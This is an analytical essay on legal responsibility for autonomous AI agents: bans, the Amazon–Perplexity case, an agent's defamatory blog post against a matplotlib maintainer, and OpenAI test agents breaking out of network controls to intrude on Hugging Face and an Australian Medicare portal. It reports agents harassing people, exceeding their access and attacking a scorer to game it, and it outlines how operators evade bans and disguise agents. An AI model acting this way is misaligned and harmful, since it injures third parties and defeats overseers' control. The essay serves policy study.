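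The employees lost access to Claude, along with their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. Anthropic later restored access. "Apparently, it was a false positive," Molina wrote, and he gave some of the credit to the attention his post had attracted. He may not know why Anthropic changed its mind. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* confirms the outline of the story but also relies on Molina's posts. If he is right, a check by Anthropic's staff did not prevent the mistake.

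A customer in Belo's position may have no claim for its losses. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that excludes liability for any loss a suspension causes, including lost profits and data. By ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic needs only a "reasonable belief" that a customer has broken the rules to suspend it. Anthropic may also suspend a customer that has done nothing wrong, for example because a supplier has cut Anthropic off.

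Molina advised other companies never to depend on a single provider. This is sensible for a business that relies on Claude, but it also makes agents harder to stop, because an operator who sets up a second model provider in case of a mistaken ban can also use it to keep the agent running after a justified one.

### Getting around a ban

X's rules forbid automated activity that incites harassment "on or off X", so X could punish an operator whose agent incited harassment by email. But at most, X could close the operator's X accounts, which wouldn't stop the emails.

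A banned operator can sign up again with a new account. X tries to prevent this by forbidding duplicate accounts and requiring developers to describe their planned use before they get API access. The description is binding, and developers may not register several applications for the same purpose. Returning under another name violates these rules, but X still has to recognize the operator. Identity checks would help, though they would also burden every honest customer.

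Switching to another model can be easier than opening a new account, especially if the agent program already has a fallback model. The new model may follow the same instructions less well or refuse some of them, but the agent keeps its memory and its other accounts.

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no model account that anyone could disable. Many operators lack suitable hardware and pay a company to run the model for them. That company can ban them, but a competitor may offer the same model, in which case the operator can switch without changing the agent's behaviour.

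Companies also have to recognise an agent before they can ban it. The blog Educated Guesswork explains why this is hard when the agent works inside its user's web browser. The browser holds the user's passwords and cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. If the agent shares them, "it's basically the user" as far as the site can tell. The site might still notice inhuman speed or regularity, but a slow agent that makes a few purchases a week would be hard to detect that way.

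A model provider receives the prompts and generates the replies, so it may see a hostile comment before anyone else does. But it may not know whether the program posted the comment, or whether the recipient had asked for blunt criticism. Anthropic's notice to Belo referred to "signals", which suggests that Anthropic was working from indirect evidence.

Even a company that recognises an agent as harmful usually has no duty to act against it. X's policy is that it "may suspend or permanently revoke" a developer's access, which leaves the decision to X. The maintainers who receive the abuse can report the account, but they are not parties to the contract between the repository and the account holder, so they cannot insist that the repository enforce its terms unless some law gives them that right.

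The company's incentives are also mixed. Its terms may protect it from claims over a mistaken suspension, and it may face no contractual penalty for ignoring a complaint. Bad publicity can push it toward or away from suspending an account. A complaint by an officer of Belo went viral, but a volunteer maintainer with a few dozen followers might wait much longer for an answer.

### Amazon against Perplexity

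Unlike the misbehaving agents discussed so far, the agent in Amazon's dispute with the AI search company Perplexity was doing what its users wanted. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look for products and order them, and Amazon wants to block the assistant.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its shop, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon (2025) described what followed in a letter to Perplexity. In August 2025 it noticed Comet's assistant at work in its shop, where Comet was presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to make its agent act openly, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the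 block.

The letter is one side's account, but Ropes & Gray also report that Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that software sends to a website to identify itself. Amazon could have used it to recognise and block the assistant. Perplexity publicly responded by accusing Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's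 permission and that the users' permission could not replace it.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users may lawfully enter online platforms, according to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* (The Indian Express). The lawyer Kieran McCarthy explains the decision in detail in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

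The CFAA penalises whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, which can mean a person or a company. The court held that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot access anything under this law. Instead, the users accessed Amazon's servers from their own computers, with the assistant's help. On this reading Perplexity never accessed Amazon, so the claim against it was likely to fail whether or not Amazon had given permission.

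The court was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA, which is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, might make criminals of ordinary customers who use agents to shop. The judges cited the traditional principle that courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to bar the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. The courts have decided only whether Amazon could have a temporary order, based on the evidence available so far.

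Amazon has, for now, lost an order under the hacking laws against Perplexity, which makes the Comet assistant, but the decision does not give users a right to bring an agent onto a site that has forbidden it. In a footnote, the judges said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Amazon could forbid its customers to use Comet and suspend those who do, although it would have to identify them and would lose their business. It can also keep trying to block the assistant by technical means.

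Eric Goldman, a law professor who added his own comments to McCarthy's article, worries that if users are the ones who accessed Amazon's computers, Amazon may be able to sue them. He also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, which made software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats. The facts are somewhat murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers operated the software themselves and the court still held RMG liable on several grounds. Amazon might similarly succeed with claims other than hacking.

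It is unclear how far the decision applies to agents that run by themselves. Ropes & Gray describes Comet's assistant as unable to operate independently because it needs directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The law firm ZwillGen expects future cases to depend on how much autonomy an agent has and how closely its developer controls what it does on the site. An agent that runs by itself might visit a shop every half hour from a rented server, with nobody at a browser. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a person must still be responsible for that access, most obviously the operator. But the judges expressly limited their decision to the facts of the case.

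### Protecting a service or excluding competitors

Platforms have good reasons to control which agents access their sites. Comet's assistant works inside password-protected accounts, where a mistake or a successful attack could expose a customer's orders and payment details. Amazon argued in its lawsuit that the assistant created security risks, and Amazon would probably have to handle the complaints if something went wrong. Sites also need to be able to block unwanted software before they can prove in court that it is dangerous. Goldman accepts that site owners need this power to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need.

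Amazon also has a commercial reason to exclude shopping agents. It sells advertising, and Perplexity argues that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". Perplexity told the appeals court that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, while Amazon called Comet's conduct "a textbook violation" of the law, according to the filings listed in Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Both companies' claims can be true, because an agent can be both a security risk and a threat to advertising income, and a ban would deal with both problems.

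Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity's appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed a brief with Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and others. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also opposed Amazon's broad interpretation of the hacking laws (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). A group can oppose that interpretation without believing that Amazon must admit every agent.

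*Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) proposes a legal right for people to reach their own data, and the online systems they depend on, with whatever tools they choose. Matt Boulos argues that people need their own agents to push back against systems that work for the platforms, such as feeds that hold their attention and software that adjusts prices to get the most out of them. At present, a platform can use its terms of service to forbid such agents. He writes that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace chat service, so that companies such as the AI search firm Glean could no longer use Slack data. His examples show that the problem extends beyond Amazon and shopping, though he has an interest in the outcome as head of policy at Imbue, a company that builds tools for AI agents.

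X's rules show some of the same tension between protecting users and protecting the company's interests. X forbids developers to use its data to train AI models, except Grok, which belongs to the same corporate group. It also forbids them to compare X's performance with that of competitors. X may be entitled to keep valuable data for itself, but neither rule does much to protect users from harmful bots. The limits on automated replies do protect users from reply spam, which was a real nuisance. The exemption for Enterprise customers is harder to judge, because X may know and trust these customers more, or it may simply be selling them an exemption.

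A lawsuit against X might have tested when removing AI agents protects a platform and when it unfairly excludes competitors. Eliza Labs, which makes the agent-building software ElizaOS, accused X of unlawfully removing AI agents from the network and sued under antitrust law, which prohibits unfair restraints on competition. The two companies later agreed to drop all claims, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents*. In December 2025, a federal court in Texas granted Eliza Labs' request to dismiss its antitrust claims "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring them again, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025). The dismissal doesn't establish whether X had a legitimate reason to remove the agents.

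Boulos doubts that antitrust law could solve the problem anyway, because it deals with abuses by monopolies and he sees blocking as an industry-wide habit. His own proposal, to stop platforms from discriminating against people "on the basis of the tools they use", still leaves room for safety. A code repository could follow that rule and suspend the maintenance agent for harassing people, since it would suspend a human for the same comments. But it could no longer ban all agents, or all agents from a particular developer, without regard to their behavior. The difficult cases would be rules that apply to everyone but restrict agents most, such as strict limits on requests per minute.

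Excluding all agents also makes it harder to stop the ones that cause harm. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify its agent after telling the company that its AI products were unwelcome. Perplexity had little reason to comply, because identifying the agent would have made it easy to block. Developers who expect the same treatment will be tempted to disguise their agents as ordinary browsers. If one of those agents misbehaves, the site may have no way to suspend it without also locking out the customer using it.

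## Who answers for an agent with many owners or none

The power to stop an agent, the duty to stop it and liability for the harm it causes often belong to different people. A platform that is allowed to suspend an account usually has no duty to do so. Riders near Boston who walked past a man trapped by an escalator could have stopped it, but American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so they were probably not liable for his death.

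Somebody can also be liable for a system they can't stop. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, give the example of Alexey Pertsev, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. A court sentenced him to more than five years in prison, but the service's code kept running on the Ethereum blockchain. Hu and Rong call this an "incapacitation gap", because even a known person can't alter the running system. In an "accountability gap", nobody can work out whom to address. Somebody may still be liable in either case, since an operator may owe damages even if nobody can find them or they have lost the password.

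### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, described the attack on him in a series of blog posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a large code repository. The change answered a request for a minor speed improvement labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had set the task aside for beginners, and matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to be involved in any contribution, so he closed the proposal.

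The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The post drew on his past contributions and personal information from the internet, and included some invented details. The agent later published an apology, but the post stayed online and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

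Shambaugh had no way to find out who was running the agent. He publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and asked for help analysing the account's activity. He used a method a reader sent him to find that the account had been active for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that the account was automated, but it didn't identify the operator. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed to run the agent to post a unique key from one of its accounts.

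Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to their statement, which Shambaugh quotes, they had set the agent up as a "social experiment" on a virtual machine with its own accounts. They had switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally and left it running.

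Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Shambaugh is well informed but can't check the operator's story. The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction to champion free speech, but the agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when those lines were added.

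The operator also shut down the agent, after Shambaugh asked them to. He had also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". This probably destroyed the history of the personality file, which Shambaugh had wanted and which might have shown who wrote the aggressive lines.

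So one person had the power to stop this agent from the beginning, knew about the harm within days, and may well have been liable for it. Shambaugh still has nobody to sue unless he can persuade a court to help him identify that person. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI systems, lists the deployer as unknown. He did receive a conditional apology, beginning with "if", which is quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The news site Ars Technica also wronged him that week, by printing quotations that an AI tool had made up. Because everyone knew whose article it was, the site withdrew it and its reporter apologised within days.

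### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

Some philosophers and lawyers think that the trouble with agents goes deeper than missing names. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) takes the term "responsibility gap" from Andreas Matthias. As *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains it, a system that learns may behave in ways its maker could not foresee, while its user has too little control to answer for it. Applied to an agent that several companies and people keep running, the argument goes like this:

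1. Someone is responsible for a harm only if they controlled its cause and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. When an agent's parts belong to different parties, no party has enough control and knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm the agent does.

The second premise fits many deployments fairly well, because the host and the model provider each see only part of what an agent does. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, calls this the old problem of "many hands" and asks who gave the instructions and who decided how much autonomy the agent would have.

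In the matplotlib case, the operator chose the agent's autonomy, schedule and mixture of models, and did not know what it would write only because they had told it not to ask. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the person responsible for an agent is usually liable for its acts but is absent when it acts and cannot supervise each one. That is true of individual acts, but the operator still controls whether the agent runs at all and, after the first complaint, also knows there is a problem. The paper's description fits best when an agent first causes an unexpected harm, or when a deployment has been orphaned and its former operator hears of no complaints.

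The first premise is false as a claim about legal liability, and was false long before AI agents existed. It is plausible as a claim about blame, because it seems unfair to condemn someone for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful and knew nothing about them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the test is whether the employer controls the manner of the work, which is much less than controlling each act. The rule can't simply be applied to AI agents, because it requires a wrong by the employee. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that AI is property under current law and has no duties, so an agent can't commit a wrong for which someone else would be liable.

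Strict liability removes that step, because the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, treating the user as the animal's keeper. A tiger's keeper pays for the damage it does, however careful they were, while a dog's keeper generally pays only if they knew that particular dog had a dangerous trait. Most agents look more like dogs, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* concedes that a user could hardly know an agent was dangerous if it misbehaved randomly and sporadically. A legislature would have to treat some kinds of agent like tigers, perhaps those that can publish or spend money without approval.

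Parts of the Act would suit agents well. An owner who abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one, and the same rule would settle who answers for many abandoned agents. Someone who takes in a stray to stop it doing damage does not become its keeper merely by taking it in. A similar rule for hosts would let them freeze a server without worrying that they had become responsible for the agent on it.

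Vehicle law goes further. In Germany, a car's keeper pays for injuries the car causes even when somebody else was driving and the keeper did nothing wrong, with exceptions for *force majeure* and, in most cases, for a car taken without the keeper's consent. In England and Wales, a private parking company that doesn't know who the driver was can generally recover its charge from the registered keeper, who can avoid paying by naming the driver. These rules work because number plates can be traced to a keeper and insurance is compulsory. Agents have no equivalent of either, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that an agent can create further agents without anyone registering them.

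A partner can owe money for what another partner did in the course of the business, even without knowing about it. This rule matters most for agents with many owners, because people can become partners without meaning to.

Liability without control or knowledge is therefore common. The remaining responsibility gap is practical, since it is unclear which of these rules courts will now apply to agents, and to whom.

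### What the law offers now

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and whose authorised acts bind the principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) uses the law of agency as an "analytic lens", a source of concepts for describing the problems with AI agents, and leaves aside how courts should apply it. An AI agent may have information its user lacks, interpret its authority too broadly, serve somebody else's interests, or delegate the work to another agent. Principals have always had these problems with human agents. Their usual remedies are pay, monitoring and punishment, but Kolt argues that these work badly on software, which by default doesn't value money or freedom and can act too fast for a person to watch.

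Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Some scholars disagree. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports that one of them, Lior, wants the law to recognise programs as agents. Victims may be better off without that change. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman's observation that principals aren't liable for acts beyond their agents' actual or apparent authority. If the law treated MJ Rathbun as a legal agent, its operator could argue that they never authorised an attack on anyone, a defence the owner of a tool doesn't have.

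An operator who isn't automatically liable may still have been negligent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The operator of MJ Rathbun could argue that nobody would have expected the attack. Shambaugh found the personality file strikingly ordinary, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. But an agent that has instructions not to back down and a blog that nobody checks is likely to offend someone eventually. Leaving the agent on for six days after the attack would be much harder to defend. The agent attacked nobody else in that time, though, so the additional harm came mainly from leaving the post online.

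A false accusation that damages someone's reputation falls under defamation law. In the United States, a private person suing over a matter of public concern must show that the publisher was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. The law is unsettled on whether an operator is negligent in this sense if it lets an agent publish posts that nobody has read first.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about refunds. AB 316 creates no new ground for suing anyone, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen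 it, or that somebody else was more at fault. The law therefore stops defendants from simply asserting a responsibility gap, but they can still argue for the premises behind it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems supplied over the internet. A manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took care, and courts can take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month can become liable in that company's place.

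The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It would help someone whose family photographs were deleted by a faulty agent, but would do little for Shambaugh because it doesn't cover reputational damage. It also makes manufacturers liable rather than people who merely use a product, so it doesn't apply to the typical operator. It excludes free software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. This exclusion may cover OpenClaw, although a company that built OpenClaw into a paid product could be liable for defects in it.

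The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases about AI. In February 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Claims against careless operators in Europe therefore still depend on each country's law.

### Ooki, Lido and groups without leaders

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens, often without managers, an office or a registered company. DAOs are the closest thing American courts have seen to many people jointly owning an agent.

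The Ooki DAO controlled software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Its founders first ran the software through a company, then handed control to the DAO's token holders. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American financial regulator, they did this to put the software beyond regulators' reach. The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 for offering illegal trading. The CFTC had no address for the DAO, so it submitted the legal papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and announced them on the DAO's forum.

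A federal judge in California accepted this in December 2022, after the CFTC had also served the two founders as token holders. He held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group of people who join for a common purpose without forming a company. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 the judge ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and take down its website.

The CFTC argued that token holders became members of the association by voting. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would discourage people from helping to run a DAO. Her objection applies with some force to co-owned agents. If voting makes someone a member, an owner who votes to shut down a harmful agent risks liability, while one who ignores the vote may be safer. Courts could avoid this by looking at how each person voted.

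Lido runs a service that lets people pool their Ether, a cryptocurrency, to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, sued the Lido DAO and four investment firms. In November 2024 another federal judge in California rejected the argument that the DAO was not a legal entity that could be sued. The judge found that the facts Samuels alleged would make Lido a general partnership. California law defines that as two or more people carrying on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not" they intend to form a partnership. Each partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. The judge let the case continue against three of the investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because Samuels had alleged that they took part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint hardly described its involvement.

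These decisions are weaker precedents than they look, because the Ooki DAO lost by not appearing in court and the Lido ruling decided only that Samuels had alleged enough to continue. But in both cases the judge refused to let a group escape a lawsuit by having no leaders. A court would probably treat the co-owners of an agent the same way, and ask who took part in decisions and whether the group was trying to make money.

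The second question could matter a great deal for volunteers, because a group that isn't carrying on a business for profit isn't a general partnership. In California it would probably be a non-profit association, whose members don't owe its debts merely because they are members, though they remain liable for their own carelessness. Forty people who share an agent's trading profits could each owe everything it loses for other people. That probably wouldn't be true of a group that shares the cost of fixing free software.

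### Should the host or the model provider pay?

None of this helps a victim who can't find any operator. The host and the model provider are easier to find, at least once somebody has traced the agent to them. They can usually afford to pay, they earn money from the agent, and they can spread the cost of its harm over all their customers. If they had to pay when the operator was missing, they would have a reason to find out who their customers were. Otherwise, the victim, who had the least to do with the agent, bears the whole loss.

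The objection is that these firms would pay for conduct they can't see. A host could learn more only by inspecting what runs on its customers' machines, which honest customers would rightly resent. Firms that fear large claims would probably also ban too many customers. Anthropic's mistaken cut-off of Belo suggests that this sometimes happens already. Careless operators could move to their own computers, where there is no host to sue. In his first post, Shambaugh assumed that most of these agents already ran on personal computers.

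This objection is strong against making firms liable from the first harmful act, but much weaker once somebody has told the firm what its customer's agent is doing, because the firm then has the knowledge and the power to act. European law already treats hosting services roughly this way. They are generally exempt from liability for what their customers store, but can lose the exemption if they learn of something illegal and don't act promptly. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives online services broad protection from claims over content that other people provide, even after a complaint. It is an open question whether section 230 protects a model provider, whose own model produced the words.

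A complaint can be false, and a competitor could use one to get a useful agent switched off. The host's staff can't easily tell whether a maintainer acted in bad faith, but they can check whether an account sent sixty comments in two days if the complaint includes the evidence. They can also pause the machine instead of wiping it. A sensible rule might make the host liable only if, after a specific complaint, it neither pauses the agent nor gets an answer from its customer, and then refuses a court's request to identify that customer. English parking law gives a car's keeper a similar choice. Under this rule, the host wouldn't have to monitor its customers.

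The same rule would suit model providers less well, because those that sell through resellers may not know whose agent a complaint is about. It would be fairer to hold providers responsible for what they can do before an agent runs, such as testing their products for foreseeable misbehaviour. In an index of 67 agents described in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), fewer than 10% of the developers had reported any external safety evaluation. The paper lists the division of liability among users, developers and intermediaries as an open question, and it is still unresolved.

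*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) leans the other way, arguing that companies offering agents on their platforms would benefit from protection against liability when agents cause accidents. Such protection would surely help the companies, but someone would still have to bear the cost of the accident.

Insurance could pay victims without anyone having to settle who was at fault. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for running agents on blockchains, proposes starting with human "sponsors" who bear full liability, then gradually replacing them with compulsory insurance and with deposits that agents forfeit when they do damage. It warns that liable sponsors would keep tight control of their agents, but to the maintainer of a software library, that control would be the main attraction. A deposit can pay out even if the operator has vanished. However, somebody would have to decide which claims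 were valid, and a deposit small enough for hobbyists to afford would not cover much harm.

### Who would answer for the maintenance agent

Suppose that the maintainer whom the maintenance agent accused of bad faith sues in California. The forty contributors make no profit from the agent.

| Party | Power to stop it | Duty to stop it | Liability for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor who left | Can revoke both keys | Arguable, and stronger once she hears of the abuse | Possible, if leaving working keys behind was careless |
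| Whoever has the server login | Can stop the program | Likely, once they know | The most likely to pay |
| The other contributors | Can only press the others to act | Doubtful | Probably limited to the common fund |
| Host | Can switch off the machine | Probably none | Unlikely |
| Reseller and model provider | Can cut off one model | Probably none | Unlikely |
| Code repository | Can close one account | Probably none | Unlikely, because of section 230 |

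A lawyer would probably first contact the contributor who left, because her name is on both accounts. That seems hard on her, because she hasn't touched the agent since leaving. Under a rule like the one for abandoned animals, she would remain the agent's keeper until someone else took over, and the remaining contributors arguably did so when they kept paying for it. California has no such rule for agents, so the maintainer would have to prove that the contributor who left was careless. The repository might also enforce its terms of service against her, whether or not the maintainer wins.

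The maintainer has a better case against anyone with the server login who has read the complaints and still lets the next batch of comments go out. AB 316 would prevent that person from arguing that the agent acted by itself. They could still say they didn't think they had the right to switch off an agent that belonged to forty people. A court might not find this persuasive, since pausing the agent would have taken seconds and done the others very little harm.

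The maintainer could also sue the forty as an association. If no officer or address can be found, the Ooki decision suggests that a message in the project's chat might help to serve the papers. If nobody answers, the court could award damages by default, and the maintainer could collect them from the common fund. If the contributors had let the agent take paid repair jobs and shared the income, the maintainer could argue that they were partners, and those who had helped run the agent might each owe the full amount.

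The contributors could have avoided much of this uncertainty by forming a company to hold the accounts and rent the server. The maintainer would then have an identifiable company to sue, though it might have very little money.

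## Tracing an agent to someone who can stop it

Anyone who wants an agent stopped, or wants compensation for what it did, first has to find a person or company behind it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face locked them out without knowing whose they were. A week later, OpenAI recognised them as its own.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents came from an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

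| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents get past OpenAI's network controls and reach the public internet |
| 9 | Agents take over a customer's program at Modal, a cloud company, and use it as a base |
| 11 | Agents read files from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and run their first command on one at 16:07 |
| 12 | At about 01:30 many of the agents stop at once, probably because something outside ended their runs |
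| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest, and the last action it later recovers is from 14:14 |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI recognises its agents |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

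Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report, which dates the intrusion itself to 11 to 13 July. Other accounts differ, mostly because they count from different events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which starts on 9 July because it includes the preparations at Modal. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion "four days later", which is correct counting from Hugging Face's announcement but was seven days after Hugging Face had stopped the agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does. METR did not examine how OpenAI found out, so the account of 19 and 20 July comes largely from OpenAI.

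Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one. Much of the evidence pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents had logged in with ordinary Hugging Face users' credentials, including fourteen that one agent found in a public dataset. They worked from a Modal customer's hijacked program and passed commands through public websites. Following the account names would have led an investigator to those users, and following the network traffic would have led to the Modal customer.

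Analysing the logs was also difficult. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because the logs were full of real attack code and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

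OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the intrusion by talking to each other. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an online storage account that its agents had been using, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

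OpenAI might have acted sooner. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning its internal network. The staff on call traced the scan to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The test continued after Hugging Face's lockout on 13 July, and on 19 July its agents were breaking into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI began shutting down the test that evening. It found and shut down the last running version of the main model's family on 29 July.

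### The Medicare portal

In a second case, OpenAI knew for weeks that an agent was its own before it told the victim. On 18 June 2026, the agent got around the blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it, as part of an internal test, to research public spending on medicines. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but no personal records.

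OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, it notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, by emailing a public mailbox. A minister later said that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

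Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, says somebody read the email on 11 September. Services Australia told the national cyber-security authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", and later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

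If the agent had identified itself as OpenAI's when it visited the site, Services Australia could in principle have phoned OpenAI in June. That might have avoided the two-month delay before OpenAI noticed. It would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI spent checking its facts, or the twelve days between its email and the agency's first question.

### What an agent identifier records

An agent identifier is a persistent mark that links an agent's actions to a registered agent or a responsible person. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues compare it to the markings on an aircraft, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and let people look up information about that aircraft and others of its type. They propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session.

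The record behind the identifier could include the system's safety certifications, its past incidents, and who to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues mainly consider identifiers issued by the deployer, the company that offers the system to users. The other party to an interaction would check the identifier. For example, a bank that received a payment request from an agent could look up the agent's identifier before deciding whether to accept the request. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an agent can have large effects, such as when it moves money or contacts real people.

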